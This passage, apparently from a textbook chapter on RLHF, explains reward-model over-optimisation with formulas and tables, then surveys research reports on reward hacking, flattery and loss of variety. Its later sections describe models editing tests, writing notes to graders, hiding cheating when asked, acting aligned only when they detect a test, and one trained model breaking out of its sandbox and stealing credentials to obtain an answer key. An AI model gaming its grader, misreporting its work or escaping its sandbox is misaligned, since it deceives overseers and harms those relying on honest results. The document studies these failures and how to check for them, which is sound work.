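$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

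The table shows one curve with illustrative values, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The learned reward is assumed to rise by 0.7 for each unit of $d$, since Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.64 |
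| 144 | 12 | 8.4 | −0.25 |

Quality peaks at a divergence of about 16. Beyond about 120, the policy is worse than before training, even though the learned reward keeps rising throughout.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the example, cutting it from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the best quality from 1.01 to 1.48 and moves the peak from a divergence of 16 to 55. Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 made almost no difference, but training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot. A policy five times as large started from higher quality and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, because it limited how far the policy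 moved but did not improve quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but raising the score still doesn't make answers worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

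The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose the developer stops at $d = 4$, collects comparisons on the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model and continues for another 4 units. Each round gains 1.01, for a total of 2.03, compared with 0.64 for going straight to $d = 8$. This assumes that the new reward model is as good near the new policy as the old one was near the start, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Their experiment also can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the smaller reward models, or cases where people choose an answer that only looks right.

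### What later experiments changed

The problem persists even without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the decline can start before DPO has finished its first pass through the data.

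No single KL divergence is safe for every model, either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies a method without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters reached divergences at which a 2.8-billion-parameter model was already severely over-optimised. A developer therefore has to measure each model's quality to find where it peaks.

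Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the problem as picking a good answer from many whose quality follows a bell curve, and prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the bound. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 units of divergence. If the gain grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases it by 22%.

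Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. But for the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted equally well. Aouad and colleagues also chose among up to 8,192 ready-made answers per prompt instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than this kind of selection to get the same improvement, so the value of 2.3 does not apply to PPO.

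The proof assumes that somebody chose all the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers were good, so it doesn't cover fresh labels on the current policy's answers.

### Cheating in production training

A checkable reward has no labellers to mislead, but the program that computes it may test for something slightly different from what its writer wanted. For example, a coding task may accept a solution that edits the tests.

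Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 because of problems in Claude's behaviour. Claude had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacks and broken tasks. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

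### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, so this cheating matters beyond coding. They taught the models about particular cheats, through either the prompt or training documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on production coding tasks where those cheats worked.

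Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with four open models. When the prompt included a description of the cheats and an instruction not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but only two did with documents alone. Misalignment spread unevenly to other behaviour. In the worst run with documents alone, a 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average misalignment rate across all the tests was 12.8%. The documents had already raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't be the whole cause.

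The effect was much stronger in a large Anthropic model. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 80 real environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no rewarded way to misbehave, so it would have passed an ordinary alignment test.

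A model can start acting on what it believes its grader rewards even if its training run isn't made up of faulty tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested saved versions from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, one set implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The model's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded late in the run than early on. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents favoured finishing and 24% if they favoured honesty, while a late version broke it 87% of the time if they favoured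 finishing and 9% if they favoured honesty.

These results all come from tasks with automatic grading. Preference training could encourage the same habit, since a labeller is also a grader, but none of these experiments tested that.

Finished models also cheat. The UK institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them did not admit it when asked. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report"; 茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and adds that reading the models' reasoning also missed some cases. Rates vary widely among newer models. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian report on tests by the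 company Gray Swan, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios.

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model didn't recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between grader and user as a test and choosing the user's side. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as its models later showed in security testing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, in everyday use, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse than Anthropic's published assessments suggested. That is one critic's impression, but it concerns tasks that are hard to check, where formal tests are weakest.

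Several remedies have some supporting evidence. Developers can remove a newly learned habit by going back to an earlier version of the policy, provided they also repair the tasks that taught it. Anthropic reports that adding environments designed to teach alignment can greatly reduce both cheating and reward-seeking. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, limited the spread in the *Shallow Beliefs* experiments, though Højmark and colleagues describe it as only a partial remedy.

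### Flattery

A reward model that perfectly captured people's preferences would still reward flattery if those people liked being flattered. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists agreeing with users among the ways policies raise a learned reward without improving.

A small bias in the labels can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose that labellers who see two equally accurate replies choose the more flattering one 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$. Training that optimised the reward correctly would therefore turn a model that flattered 20% of users into one that flattered 65%.

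In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic evaluations and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off. Users' approval can't serve as the test for a fault that comes from rewarding their approval.

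### Loss of variety

By the same arithmetic, optimising the reward can make a policy's outputs less varied. The warfarin warning might have ten equally good wordings, all equally likely at first. If the reward model happens to score one of them 0.3 higher than the rest, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy uses that wording 69% of the time. Its entropy is then lower than that of a policy choosing evenly among four wordings. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would use the favoured wording every time.

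*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes this collapse to too weak a penalty and recommends a stronger one. A stronger penalty works, but it also limits the changes the developer wants. With $\beta = 0.3$, the favoured wording's share falls to 23%, but the odds of a bleeding warning that scores 1 point higher rise by a factor of only 28, instead of 22,000.

The direct evidence that training reduces variety is clearer for checkable rewards. For example, pass@256 fell during Yue and colleagues' mathematics run. Less variety does little harm to a patient who needs one safe answer. It matters more for fiction and brainstorming, and in later training, where a group of identical attempts provides no training signal.

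### What the checks cost

Over-optimisation is hard to see from inside a run, because, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* points out, the run looks healthy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends judging the finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks of its confidence. Each failure needs its own test:

| Failure | Sign during the run | Check that can catch it |
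|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Learned reward rises while human win rate stalls or falls | People compare saved versions of the policy |
| Padding | Replies lengthen as the reward rises | Compare replies of similar length |
| Cheating on checkable tasks | Edited tests, or notes addressed to a grader | Automatic review of attempts, with people reading those it flags |
| Serving the grader | Often none | Tests with a visible grader and a way to cheat; copies trained on opposite documents |
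| Flattery | Approval rises but accuracy doesn't | Ask the same question with and without the user's mistaken opinion |
| Loss of variety | Answers to the same prompt converge | Count distinct answers in repeated samples |

The small run in the computing budget has an 8-billion-parameter policy, $10,000 of comparisons and at most $52 of computation. Refreshing half the labels once costs $5,000. Early stopping is free, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the cheapest way to find out is to compare neighbouring versions directly. If people prefer the later version only 45% of the time, 400 comparisons are enough to detect the decline at about two standard errors. Four such tests cost $1,600. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raises the arithmetic per token from $12N$ to $27.5N$, which adds at most $67 to the cost of the whole run, not counting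 the larger model's training.

Together, the precautions add about two-thirds to the original cost, nearly all of it for human time. The larger reward model is by far the cheapest precaution, so it makes sense to buy that first, but it won't reduce flattery because it learns from the same labellers.

For long runs on checkable tasks, the cost is mostly lost computation and review. Losing three days of a four-week run wastes 11% of the run. Having an AI judge read 256,000 attempts at a cent each would cost about $2,560. If the judge flagged 1% of them, having people check those at a dollar each would cost another $2,560. Long coding attempts would cost more to read. Anthropic's experience suggests that human review is a weak point, so the developer should also test whether reviewers dismiss real faults.

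### Errors that come from imitation

Supervised training needs checking as well. A model copies its demonstrators' mistakes along with their skill, and can learn to invent facts from demonstrations that go beyond its own knowledge. It can also learn to cheat from examples. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two open models on exploits and then testing them on 13 new kinds. Without being prompted to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. In one Anthropic experiment, training on documents that only discussed cheating changed how often a model cheated, mostly within the first 59 million tokens.

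Imitation reproduces errors at roughly the rate they appear in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning can make them rarer or more common. If 10% of the pharmacists' demonstrations leave out the bleeding warning, a model that imitates them faithfully will leave it out about 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning could almost eliminate that error, because labellers can see that the warning is missing and mark the reply down. But if labellers can't see an error, or slightly prefer replies that contain it, reinforcement learning can raise its rate from 20% to 65%.

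A fair comparison therefore depends on which errors the judges can recognise. Both finished models should also face the same tests, and both budgets should include the $1,600 of human comparisons. Only the refreshed labels and the larger reward model are extra costs of reinforcement learning. If the demonstrations came from another model, the developer should test that model for flattery and cheating before copying it.
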